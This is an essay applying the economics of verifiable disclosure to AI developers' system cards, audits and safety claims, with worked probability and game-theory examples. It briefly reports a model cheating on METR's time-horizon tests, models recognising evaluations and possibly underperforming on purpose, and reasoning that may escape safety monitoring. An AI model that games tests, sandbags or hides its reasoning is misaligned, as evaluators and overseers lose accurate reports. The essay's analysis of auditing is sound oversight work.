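# Verifiable disclosure by AI developers: how certified and audited claims change what regulators, customers and the public believe

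## What AI developers disclose, and to whom

Verifiable disclosure is the release of information in a form that outsiders can check. The theory comes from economics, which has long studied sellers who know more than their buyers. Artificial intelligence is a strong case of the same problem. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, know how they built a system, which tests it failed and what worries their own staff. Regulators, customers, investors and the public know mostly what those companies choose to publish, and they have to act on it. Developers benefit from favourable beliefs, even false ones, so outsiders need to know when a disclosure should change their minds.

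Developers publish a system card with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It states that Astra meets OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement (roughly, the ability to help build better AI systems), while Sol "does not reach the High threshold" (quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI sets this threshold itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open new and unprecedented pathways. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model at High, so a finding below High exempts the company from that requirement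 in that category.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the model and judged the results. The card has a section on the evaluations behind the judgment, but a reader who cannot inspect Sol cannot tell how hard anyone tried to get a good performance out of it. The other evidence is mixed. OpenAI made an unwelcome admission about Astra in the same passage, for which Mowshowitz gave it credit, so the company does not place every model below the threshold. But *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's launch post for customers, puts Sol within half a point of Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. Sol could still be below the threshold, because coding is only part of AI research and two similar models can fall on either side of a threshold. Still, a careful reader would want to know how far below it Sol is.

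### Four kinds of claim

The statement about Sol is a claim about capability, meaning what a model can do. Such claims usually come as test scores. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports scores from the same card for an internal test on recently published flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, against 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A developer wants different readers to believe different things about capability, because customers pay for skill with software and regulators worry about skill at breaking into it, though the two are largely the same skill.

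Other claims concern safeguards, such as how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests and how well the filters around it catch what it lets through. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, some from real use and some from people whose job was to provoke it. Claims like this depend heavily on which version of the system was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, received several variants of Astra before release. With the surrounding filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.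 The claim "the product refuses these requests" would therefore have been true even before the update, when one of the two layers of defence, the model's own refusals, was nearly missing.

A third group of claims is about what the company does internally. Infobae reports that OpenAI built a central system, Control Room, which monitors the tasks its models carry out and can stop them. When an earlier Astra model was in development, OpenAI announced that it had paused any work on the model that fell short of its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Evidence for either statement would have to come from logs, staff interviews and visits, because nobody can confirm them by questioning a chatbot.

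Finally, developers make claims about a model's internals: its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations while it runs, and the data and procedure used to train it. The change log of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 system card refers to a practice of not training on the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. The practice matters because safety staff read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and training on it could teach a model to write what the staff want to see. The public might not be able to tell from a model's answers whether it was trained this way. Outsiders had a similar problem in a dispute over GPT-6 Astra, whose structure only OpenAI could examine. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) describes reports that Astra used "recurrent depth", a technique that moves some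 reasoning out of readable text and into internal computation. Researchers worried that this would make the model harder to monitor, and OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was working to preserve monitoring.

A single sentence often depends on several kinds of claim. "Sol is below High" is about capability, but its reliability depends on whether staff tested Sol seriously, which is a matter of company practice, and whether the model deliberately underperformed, which is a matter of its internals.

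### The documents and their readers

System cards mix all of this together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training data, internal use, resistance to attacks, alignment and the monitoring of reasoning, and includes evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A risk report, by contrast, is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. In one, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", where sabotage means autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A broader Anthropic risk report covers more models, including a version for government use, and more dangers, such as automated research and sabotage inside other AI developers. Such a report can reach a wrong conclusion from correct facts if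 its reasoning is flawed.

Safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are closer to conditional promises that the company will take certain measures if a model reaches a certain level. They also define the terms used in system cards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and judged the related risk no greater than that of its earlier Mythos 5. On that basis, it applied the same protections as for Claude Opus 4.8, so a reader who doubts the classification has reason to doubt the protections too. Some laws now also require developers to give a regulator material that the public does not see.

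Regulators use disclosures to decide whether to permit or restrict a model, customers to decide whether to buy it and what work to give it, investors to decide whether to put money into the company, and members of the public to decide how far to trust the product and the firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds insurers, some of whom exclude all harm from AI from their coverage because they cannot estimate it.

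These readers do not all get the same information. SecureBio worked with a variant of Astra that had no biological safeguards, which OpenAI has never released. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought before the model's launch. For future audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public summaries or redacted reports, and giving the full text to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. There are good reasons for these differences. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a pathogen would be useful to that person, and trade secrets are worth money. But the public then has to trust the evaluator's summary, much as it would otherwise have had to trust the developer's.

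### One claim in three forms

Economists classify disclosures by how hard they are to make falsely. If OpenAI wrote "GPT-6.2 Sol is below the High threshold for AI self-improvement" and added nothing, that would be cheap talk, a statement a developer could make at no expense whether or not it was true. Actual system cards are more than cheap talk, because they contain results that might later embarrass the company, and a false statement can bring a penalty in some places. But a careless competitor can still copy the sentence without doing the work behind it. Brundage and colleagues see a risk of adverse selection, in which the worse product drives out the better, because "less cautious actors can make similar claims at lower expense".

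If OpenAI published the self-improvement tasks and scoring rules, and let outsiders run them on the same Sol that customers use, the results would come close to verifiable evidence, which a developer can withhold but can show only if the facts it points to are true. The results would establish only how Sol scored on these tasks under these conditions, which is narrower than the original claim that Sol is "below High". A high score would prove that Sol has the skill, but a low score would prove only that nobody brought the skill out. The "below High" claim rests on a low score, so the results could not prove that Sol lacks the skill.

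Or suppose that an independent body with access the public lacks examines Sol and declares that it falls below the threshold. This is certification, a statement by an independent party that a claim met a stated test. The reader now has to trust the certifier instead of OpenAI, and has to check exactly what the certifier certified. For the previous generation of models, OpenAI stated in the GPT-5.6 system card that none of the three reached High in self-improvement. METR examined one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, and, according to Buntz, concluded that it did not reach Critical. That conclusion was consistent with OpenAI's claim but did not certify it, because Critical is the higher threshold and a model below it may still be above High.

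### How far a disclosure should move a reader

Probability theory gives a way to measure the difference between these forms. Imagine a regulator who considers a new model as likely to be safe as unsafe. The 50% she gives to "safe" is her prior, her probability before she sees the evidence. The developer then shows her a test that a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe model 5% of the time, and this model passes. Out of 200 such models, half of them safe, 90 safe ones and 5 unsafe ones would pass. Of the 95 that pass, 90 are safe, so her posterior, the probability she should hold after the evidence, is about 95%:

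P(safe | pass) = (0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50) ≈ 0.947

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 90 divided by 5, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, so even odds become 18 to 1.

Cheap talk has a likelihood ratio of 1 because the developer would make the same statement whether or not its model is safe, so the regulator's belief doesn't change. Evidence that can be produced only if the claim is true has an infinite ratio, since an unsafe model would never pass. Most tests and certifiers fall between these extremes.

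Two readers can also see the same pass and rightly reach different conclusions. A sceptic who starts at 10% has prior odds of 1 to 9, which a pass raises to 2 to 1, or about 67%. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that an unsafe model would pass 5% of the time. That rate is hard to estimate when models can recognise a test. OpenAI reported more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If an unsafe model behaved well enough under test to pass 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio would drop from 18 to 1.5, and the regulator who began at 50% would finish at 60%.

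Whether to act on a safety claim depends on the stakes as well as the posterior probability that the claim is true. At odds of 18 to 1 in the claim's favor, acting on it is worthwhile only if the loss from being wrong is less than 18 times the gain from being right. A firm trying out a coding assistant that it can cancel next month may easily meet that condition. A regulator deciding on a model that might help someone start an epidemic probably does not, so she needs much stronger evidence than the firm does for the same claim.

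### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) introduced the phrase "verifiable claims" to this field in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by some sixty authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. They wanted developers to move from ethical principles, which outsiders could not enforce, to precise statements that outsiders could test. They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely to be true. In the terms above, some obtainable evidence must have a likelihood ratio other than 1. This definition is looser than the economists' notion of evidence that nobody can forge. Brundage and colleagues conceded that not all important claims can be verified.

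The 2026 paper on auditing distinguishes between activities that people often confuse. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. The paper uses "assessment" for work that involves either or both.

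METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It still reached a conclusion about whether the model was below Critical, so that conclusion must have rested on more than the time-horizon score.

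Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. They want auditors of the most advanced developers to be independent and to have deep, secure access to non-public information, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit gives. An auditor of the claim about GPT-6.2 Sol would rerun the tests and also ask who at OpenAI chose them, whether anyone left out a bad result, how much effort went into getting the model to perform, and whether whoever made the final judgment was under pressure to meet a launch date.

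## Voluntary disclosure: what an audience can infer from evidence and from silence

Most readers of an OpenAI system card cannot ask the company, as an auditor can, whether anyone left out a bad result. They have to reason from what the company published and what it omitted. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, usually with salesmen or company managers as the examples. In the simplest version of their model, a reader can work out everything, because a developer that withholds a result reveals that the result is bad. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, and some of them fail badly for AI.

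### Evidence as a set of possible senders

A developer's type, θ (theta), is whatever it knows about its model that the audience does not. For simplicity, θ here is a safety grade from 1, the most dangerous, to 5, the safest. A developer of type θ can send only the messages in a set M(θ), which may include test reports, certificates or bare assertions. The sets differ because some developers can produce documents that others cannot.

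A message m then certifies the event "θ is a type that could send m". Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, write this as

M⁻¹(m) = {θ : m ∈ M(θ)}

Suppose a testing body gives a pass to any model of grade 3 or above. Developers with grades 3, 4 and 5 can show the pass, so it certifies {3, 4, 5}. A reader who sees it can rule out grades 1 and 2, even without trusting the developer. Developers with any of the five grades can write "our model is safe", so that sentence is cheap talk. It certifies {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and doesn't let the reader rule out any grade.

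Silence is also a message that every type can send. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020) draw the model as a graph with a line from each type to each message it can send. Silence is their example of a "global signal", a message linked to every type. Silence therefore does not logically rule out any type, but a reader can still ask why a developer stayed silent when it could have sent something else. A developer with grade 5, for example, could have shown the pass and presumably would have wanted to.

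### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out the full consequences of this reasoning. Suppose that the five grades are equally likely, that every developer can prove its own grade for free, and that each wants the audience to expect as high a grade as possible. If nobody disclosed, the audience would expect the average grade, which is 3, so a developer with grade 5 gains by disclosing. The audience then knows that a silent developer is not a 5 and lowers its estimate to 2.5. That gives a developer with grade 4 a strong reason to disclose, and the same reasoning then applies to grade 3 and grade 2.

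| Grades still silent | What the audience expects of a silent developer | Next grade to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

A developer with grade 4 would gain by disclosing even in the top row, but the order of the steps doesn't affect the outcome. The steps describe how a developer reasons when deciding what to publish, knowing that the audience can reason the same way, rather than events that happen over time. By the end of this process, which economists call unraveling, the audience takes silence to mean grade 1, and even a developer with grade 2 publishes its poor result so that nobody assumes it did worse.

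The same reasoning applies to vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples may leave out information but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six apples" on the label, the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. An AI developer that reports a safeguard as blocking "over 90%" of attacks invites the inference that the true figure is barely above 90%, since a developer with a figure of 98% would have reported it. Grossman was particularly struck that the argument works even for a monopolist, because it requires only that buyers think about the seller's motives. That matters for AI, where few companies make the most capable models.

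Milgrom gives a shorter proof, in a model meant for regulated firms and their regulators as well as for salesmen. A developer can always prove its exact grade, so it never sends a message that leads the audience to estimate a lower one. An audience that reasons correctly also can't overestimate developers on average. Since no estimate is too low, none can be too high either, and the audience estimates every developer's grade correctly.

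Both versions require that the audience knows the developer has evidence and that the developer can show it at no cost. The audience must also know which way the developer wants to move the audience's beliefs, and the developer must gain from every shift in that direction. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) points out that this last condition may not hold if the audience only makes a yes-or-no decision. Finally, the audience must notice what the developer leaves out.

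The argument also assumes that developers cannot forge evidence. If they could, M(θ) would be the same for every type and disclosure would be cheap talk. Grossman assumes that sellers do not lie, partly to find out what a duty to disclose would add to a law against fraud, and partly because buyers would ignore any checkable claim that a seller refused to guarantee. He concedes that some claims are too vague to check, and gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our safest model yet" is also too vague to check unless the developer says what it measured.

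### When the audience does not know whether evidence exists

Milgrom recognized that he had made a very strong assumption, that the buyer can check each fact about the product and also the seller's claim to have reported everything it knows. A reader of a system card can't check whether the developer has reported everything. If the card gives no result for a dangerous skill, the developer may have run the test and disliked the result, or never run it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a common theme in later research, that unraveling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence a sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none.

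Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts because investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. Releasing such information would move the share price without harming the business. Jung and Kwon developed the model in 1988, and it has a simple solution if quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

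Suppose a developer has evidence of its quality with probability p. Without evidence, it has to stay silent. With evidence, it discloses if its quality is at least some threshold t. Silence therefore comes from two groups. Developers without evidence are a fraction 1 − p of the total, and their average quality is 1/2. Developers that have evidence and hide it are a fraction pt, and their average quality is t/2. The average quality of everyone who is silent is

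V = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between proving its quality, which gets it t, and staying silent, which gets it V. Setting V equal to t and multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution of this quadratic is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

Under this solution, the total share of developers that stay silent, (1 − p) + pt, equals √(1 − p). The share of silent developers with nothing to show is therefore (1 − p) divided by √(1 − p), which also equals √(1 − p).

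| Chance that evidence exists (p) | Quality below which developers hide it (t) | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of the silent that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The threshold equals the audience's estimate of a silent developer's quality, so at p = 0.9 silence lowers that estimate from 0.5 to 0.24. A developer with quality 0.05 is still much better off silent, because disclosing its evidence would lower the estimate to 0.05. Good developers that happen to have no evidence are worse off, since the audience can't tell them from the ones hiding something. Even a little doubt about whether a developer has evidence is enough for some to hide bad results. If 99% of developers have evidence, the worst 9% of those still do better by staying silent.

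For an AI developer, p depends on things that a reader can often find out. If the company's safety framework commits it to a test before release, or its last system card reported that test, it very probably has a result for the new model too. A missing result means much less when the company is small and has no testing staff.

The model takes p as given, although developers choose which tests to run. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies senders who must pay to acquire evidence. It finds that the audience does worse when it can see whether the sender looked for evidence, because the sender can then commit to looking less. If everyone knows that a developer has not tested for some danger, its silence arouses no suspicion, because it has no result to hide. The paper also finds that the audience never does worse, and sometimes does better, when the sender must pay to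 certify a result. Milgrom's averaging argument suggests why. Under full disclosure, a developer can expect the average grade whether or not it pays for a test, so it gains nothing by testing. It has more reason to test if it can withhold a bad result.

### When disclosure is costly

Verrecchia (1983) kept Grossman's and Milgrom's assumption that everyone knows the evidence exists, but made it costly to disclose. Suppose disclosure costs every developer the same amount c, and quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If developers below t stay silent, the audience expects quality t/2 from them. A developer at the threshold gets t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent, so

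t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

When disclosure costs 0.1, the worst fifth of developers stay silent. When it costs 0.5 or more, nobody gains by disclosing. In this model the audience knows that the silent developers are the worst. It estimates their quality at c, which is exactly their average, but it can't tell those near the threshold from those near zero.

An audience may doubt that a developer has evidence, as in Dye's model, when disclosure is also costly, as in Verrecchia's. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation for the disclosure threshold that covers both. It reduces to Dye's threshold when the cost is zero and to Verrecchia's when the developer certainly has evidence. If the probability of having evidence (p) is 0.9 and the cost of disclosure (c) is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the doubt alone and 0.20 for the cost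 alone.

For an AI developer, c includes money, staff time, the loss of trade secrets and legal exposure. A full account of how a company tests a model, or of why its safeguards work, can show competitors how it built them. A published test result is a dated record that the company knew of a hazard, and anyone who later sues the company will want that record. Bertomeu and colleagues count lawsuits, competitors' reactions and the expense of collecting data among the costs in their model. They also allow c to be negative, as it would be if a company faced a penalty for saying nothing.

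The risk that published detail will be misused is harder to fit into the model. If a developer explained exactly how an AI model helped with a pathogen, most of the harm would fall on other people, but c includes only the developer's own losses, such as liability or damage to its reputation. The public may well want the developer to withhold such detail. But a developer whose real worry is an embarrassing result can give the same excuse, and readers can't tell which reason is the real one. One remedy is to show the evidence to a regulator in confidence, which lowers c. If confidentiality cut c from 0.15 to 0.05, the threshold would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and developers between those two thresholds would disclose to the regulator although they would not have published.

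These costs also differ between developers, which changes what an audience can infer from silence. Trade secrets are worth most to the companies with the best methods. Suppose disclosure reduces what a developer earns from its quality by a fixed share. If the share is below half, unraveling still happens, because the best silent developer would keep more than half of those earnings by disclosing, while silence earns it only the average for the silent group. If the share is above half, the best developer may stay silent along with everyone else, and silence then carries no information. Legal exposure is heaviest for companies with bad results, so it keeps the silent group at the bottom of the range, and silence remains a sign of bad results.

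Bertomeu and colleagues argue that outsiders usually can't observe these costs, so they treat c as random. They fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated costs that were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which they argue the older models can't explain. They also show that full disclosure is possible even when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common belief. If disastrous types are common enough, developers will accept a moderate cost to prove that they are not among them. A reader who believes that some AI models are catastrophically dangerous, and who takes silence as a possible sign of one, gives the other developers a reason to disclose.

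The same facts can support more than one reading of silence. Bertomeu and colleagues analyze a market with a fixed disclosure cost of 3, in which firms come from two groups, one generally more valuable than the other. Investors could consistently value a silent firm at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. Each valuation holds because firms respond to it: if investors expect little of silent firms, the better firms disclose and leave the weaker ones silent, while if investors expect more, better firms stay silent too. The meaning of silence therefore depends partly on convention, and AI developers and their audiences have had only a few years to form one.

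### Customers and regulators as readers of the same result

All of these models assume that every developer wants the audience to believe the same thing. Claims about safeguards mostly fit this assumption, since customers and regulators both prefer an AI system that resists attack. Claims about capability don't fit it, because a high score can attract customers but alarm regulators. A reader who wants to adjust for the developer's motives therefore needs to know whether the developer wanted the system to look more capable or less.

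Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) studies the cheap-talk version, comparing what a sender can credibly tell two listeners separately and together. A second listener sometimes makes talk believable. In private, a developer would exaggerate its model's power to customers and play it down to a regulator, so neither should believe the developer. In public, an exaggeration that pleases customers also attracts the regulator's scrutiny, so the two temptations may cancel out. But a second listener can also discourage honesty. A developer might honestly warn a regulator about a weakness in private, but not with its customers listening.

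In *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent* (1990), Alfred Wagenhofer models a firm whose verifiable report affects its share price and may also provoke an opponent into acting against it. He finds that full disclosure is always an equilibrium, but there can be others in which the firm withholds some of what it knows. In an equilibrium, the firm does the best it can given how others interpret what it discloses or withholds, and their interpretations are correct.

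A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model's capability is equally likely to be low, middle or high, and each developer can prove its model's level. Customers pay according to the capability they expect. A regulator restricts any model it thinks is at least 60% likely to have high capability, and the restriction costs the developer 7.

| True capability | Customers pay, if they know it | Cost of restriction | Developer's net gain from disclosing |
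|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| High | 6 | 7 | −1 |

If everyone assumes that a silent developer has a high-capability model, silence earns −1 and no developer gains by it. If everyone instead expects both the low and the high developers to stay silent, customers pay a silent developer 3, halfway between 0 and 6. The regulator thinks the model is 50% likely to be high, which is below the 60% at which it acts, so it does not intervene. The low developer prefers 3 to 0 and the high developer prefers 3 to −1, so both stay silent, while the middle developer discloses and earns 4. Both patterns are stable. In the second, the low developer is paid more because customers think its model might be high, and the high developer avoids regulation because the regulator thinks its model might be low. The regulator could prevent this by lowering its threshold to 40%. Silence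 would then earn 3 − 7 = −4, and the low developer would prefer to prove that its model is weak.

### A general condition for full disclosure

Hagenbach and colleagues found a condition that covers all these cases as long as disclosure is free. It can be described with a diagram in which each type of developer is a dot, and an arrow runs from one type to another if a developer of the first type would gain from being mistaken for the second. With the five safety grades, every arrow points to a safer grade, because every developer would like the audience to think it safer.

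Each message could have been sent by some set of types. A "worst-case type" in that set is one that no other type in the set wants to impersonate, so no arrows run to it from the others. The audience can safely attribute an unexpected or vague message to this type, because no developer then gains from being vague. Grossman's buyer does this when he assumes that a box with no label is empty.

The 2014 theorem says that full disclosure is possible, with an audience that attributes each unexpected message to a single type, if and only if two things hold:

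- Every message, including silence, has a worst-case type among the types that could have sent it.
- Every type has a message of its own for which it is the worst-case type.

The worst-case types always exist if the arrows never form a loop. To meet the requirement about messages, a grade 4 developer needs only a certificate of "grade 4 or better", not proof that its grade is exactly 4. This is enough because the only other developers that could show the certificate have higher grades, and they don't want to be mistaken for a grade 4.

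For dangerous capabilities, though, developers may not have the evidence they need to prove that a model lacks the capability. A high score on a test proves that a model can help with an attack, but a low score doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may not have tried hard to draw the skill out.

When the audience is a customer who wants skill, a developer whose model is not capable wants to pass for one whose model is. The capable developer shows its high score, the customer treats everyone else as not capable, and he learns the truth. When the audience is a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities, the developer of a dangerous model wants to pass for the developer of a harmless one. The developer of the harmless model wants to stand out, but the other developer can send all the same messages, including a low score, and the regulator's scepticism cannot make up for the missing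 evidence. The same test can therefore reveal a model's capability to customers but not to regulators. To help a regulator, a test needs evidence of effort that the developer of a dangerous model could not also produce, such as a record of how hard an outsider tried to get the model to succeed.

Loops cause a different problem, which Hagenbach and colleagues illustrate with a sender whose bias the audience doesn't know. In AI terms, suppose the audience must treat a model as either powerful or weak. Some developers want to attract customers and prefer that their model be treated as powerful. Others fear regulation and prefer that theirs be treated as weak. The audience can't tell which kind of developer it faces. All four combinations of motive and model are equally likely, and every developer can prove whether its model is powerful or weak. A customer-minded developer with a weak model would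 like to pass for a regulation-shy one with a powerful model, and the regulation-shy developer would like the reverse, which creates a loop. However the audience interprets silence, one of these two developers benefits from it, so there is no worst-case type that the audience can assume a silent developer to be.

The two developers whose results suit them disclose, and the other two stay silent. Since one of the silent developers has a powerful model and the other a weak one, an audience that hears nothing still puts the chance of a powerful model at 50%. A regulator can still force full disclosure if it has a third response that both kinds of developer dislike more than an honest verdict, such as keeping the model off the market until it sees results. But the threat is credible only if the regulator would rather keep the model off the market than guess whether it is powerful.

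In *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet ran an experiment with games of this kind. Receivers did better when the arrows had no loop, and senders did better when there was one. The pattern fits the theory, although the results matched a model in which players don't reason all the way to equilibrium.

### A developer that publishes no safety results

Suppose a developer releases an AI model without publishing any results on how well its safeguards work. Customers and regulators both want strong safeguards, so the developer clearly wants its safeguards to look strong. A reader can start with Dye's model and ask how likely the developer is to have results.

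If the developer is a large company that has promised to run such tests, p, the probability that it has evidence, might be 0.9. A developer in the better half of the range would then be silent only if it had no evidence, which happens 10% of the time. One in the worse half would be silent about 53% of the time. Silence is therefore about 5.3 times as likely from a developer in the worse half, and a reader who began with even odds should now be about 84% confident that the developer is in that half. For a small company with p at 0.3, the rates of silence are 70% and 97%, so the ratio is only 1.4 and the reader should be about 58% confident.

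Neither calculation includes a cost of disclosure. In Verrecchia's model, a known cost that is the same for every developer makes more of them stay silent, but the silent ones are still the worst. Silence becomes much weaker evidence of poor quality if the cost is high for good developers in particular. A company that says it withheld its results to protect its methods is claiming to be a good developer with a high cost, and a reader can test the claim by asking what the results would reveal. A bare pass rate reveals much less about how a filter works than a full description of the attacks that beat it, so protecting methods is a weak reason to withhold the rate.

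Silence about dangerous capabilities supports a weaker conclusion. The developer might be hiding a strong result from regulators or a weak one from customers, or it might have found nothing and have no way of proving it. If the company sells mainly on raw ability and its competitors publish high scores, readers can guess that a weak result is more likely. They can guess that a strong result is more likely if a strict law applies above some level of capability.

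In both cases, the reader would learn a lot if the developer said whether it ran the test. This would reveal almost no secrets, and an auditor could later check the answer against the company's records. If the developer ran the test but won't show the result, then p, the probability that it has a result, is 1, and only the expense or harm of disclosure can excuse the silence. If it didn't run the test, the missing result is no longer evidence of a bad one, but the developer has released a model without knowing how well its safeguards work.

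## How the choice of tests and of reported results shifts beliefs

A developer that tests its own model chooses the test, and that choice can change a regulator's decision even if the developer publishes the full result and the regulator draws the right conclusion from it. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their best-known example is about a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, but the same numbers apply to an AI developer that wants a regulator to approve its model.

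### A lenient test and a careful regulator

Suppose 30% of new models are safe, and a regulator approves a model if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no evidence she would approve none, and with a perfect test she would approve 30%. The developer wants approval whether or not its model is safe. Before it knows how the model will do, it commits to publishing the result of a test that safe models always pass and unsafe models pass 3/7 of the time. Out of 100 models, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A model that passes is therefore 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for approval, so the regulator approves all 60 that pass.

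Nobody has lied to her, and she knows how lenient the test is. Her belief rises from 30% to 50% after a pass and falls to zero after a failure. Since 60% of models pass, her average belief is still 30%. No test can raise the average belief of someone who interprets it correctly, but the developer can choose how often models pass and how much a pass raises her belief. Here it chose a test that models pass often, with each pass raising her belief just enough for her to approve the model. If she minds both kinds of mistake equally, she gains nothing from the test. She was right about 70 models in 100 when she rejected everything, and she is still right about 70, because she approves 30 safe models and rejects 40 unsafe ones.

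If she requires 90%, the developer needs a stricter test, one that only 1 in 21 unsafe models passes. About 3 unsafe models then pass along with the 30 safe ones, and she approves a third of all models. In general, if the prior p is below the threshold t, the highest approval rate the developer can reach is

approval rate = p / t

She approves only when her belief is at least t, and her beliefs have to average p, so the approval rate times t can't exceed p.

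Under this formula, the regulator has a reason to demand more certainty than her own interests require. If she minds approving an unsafe model as much as rejecting a safe one, but has a reputation for insisting on a 90% chance of safety, she ends up right about 97 models in 100. That reputation is hard to keep, because sooner or later a developer will bring evidence that its model is 60% likely to be safe, and she will be tempted to approve it.

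### Pooling when the decision is yes or no

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) separates the developer's commitment into three parts: the audience sees which test the developer chose, it sees the whole result, and the developer can't fake anything. A reader of a system card can't assume the first two hold.

Titova and Zhang drop the commitment and suppose that the developer already knows how safe its model is and chooses which true statement to make about it. If models are either safe or unsafe, the developer can't reach the 60% approval rate. That rate would require developers of unsafe models to make the statement that wins approval only 3/7 of the time, but they would always make it. Developers of safe models instead prove that their models are safe, and the regulator approves 30% of models.

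The outcome changes when safety is a matter of degree. Suppose models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the regulator counts a score of 70 or more as safe. Every developer whose model scores above 40 discloses only that fact, and developers with lower scores can't make the same claim. The claim is true of 60% of models, and half of those are safe, which is enough for her to approve them all. A developer with a score of 95 could prove more, but it already has approval and gains nothing by distinguishing itself from one with 45, so unraveling doesn't start.

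Titova and Zhang prove that this works generally. If the audience chooses between two actions and types vary continuously, some equilibrium gives the sender the same payoff as commitment would. If there are many separate types, each rare, the sender can get very close to that payoff.

There are other equilibria, including one in which every developer reveals its exact score. If the regulator takes "above 40" to mean exactly 40, as Grossman's buyer would, developers with safe models have to prove that they reach 70, and approvals fall back to 30%. The outcome depends on how vague a statement the regulator usually accepts. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Sol is below the High threshold is similarly vague, since it gives a bound but not an exact score. A regulator who always asks how far below makes it harder for developers to pool.

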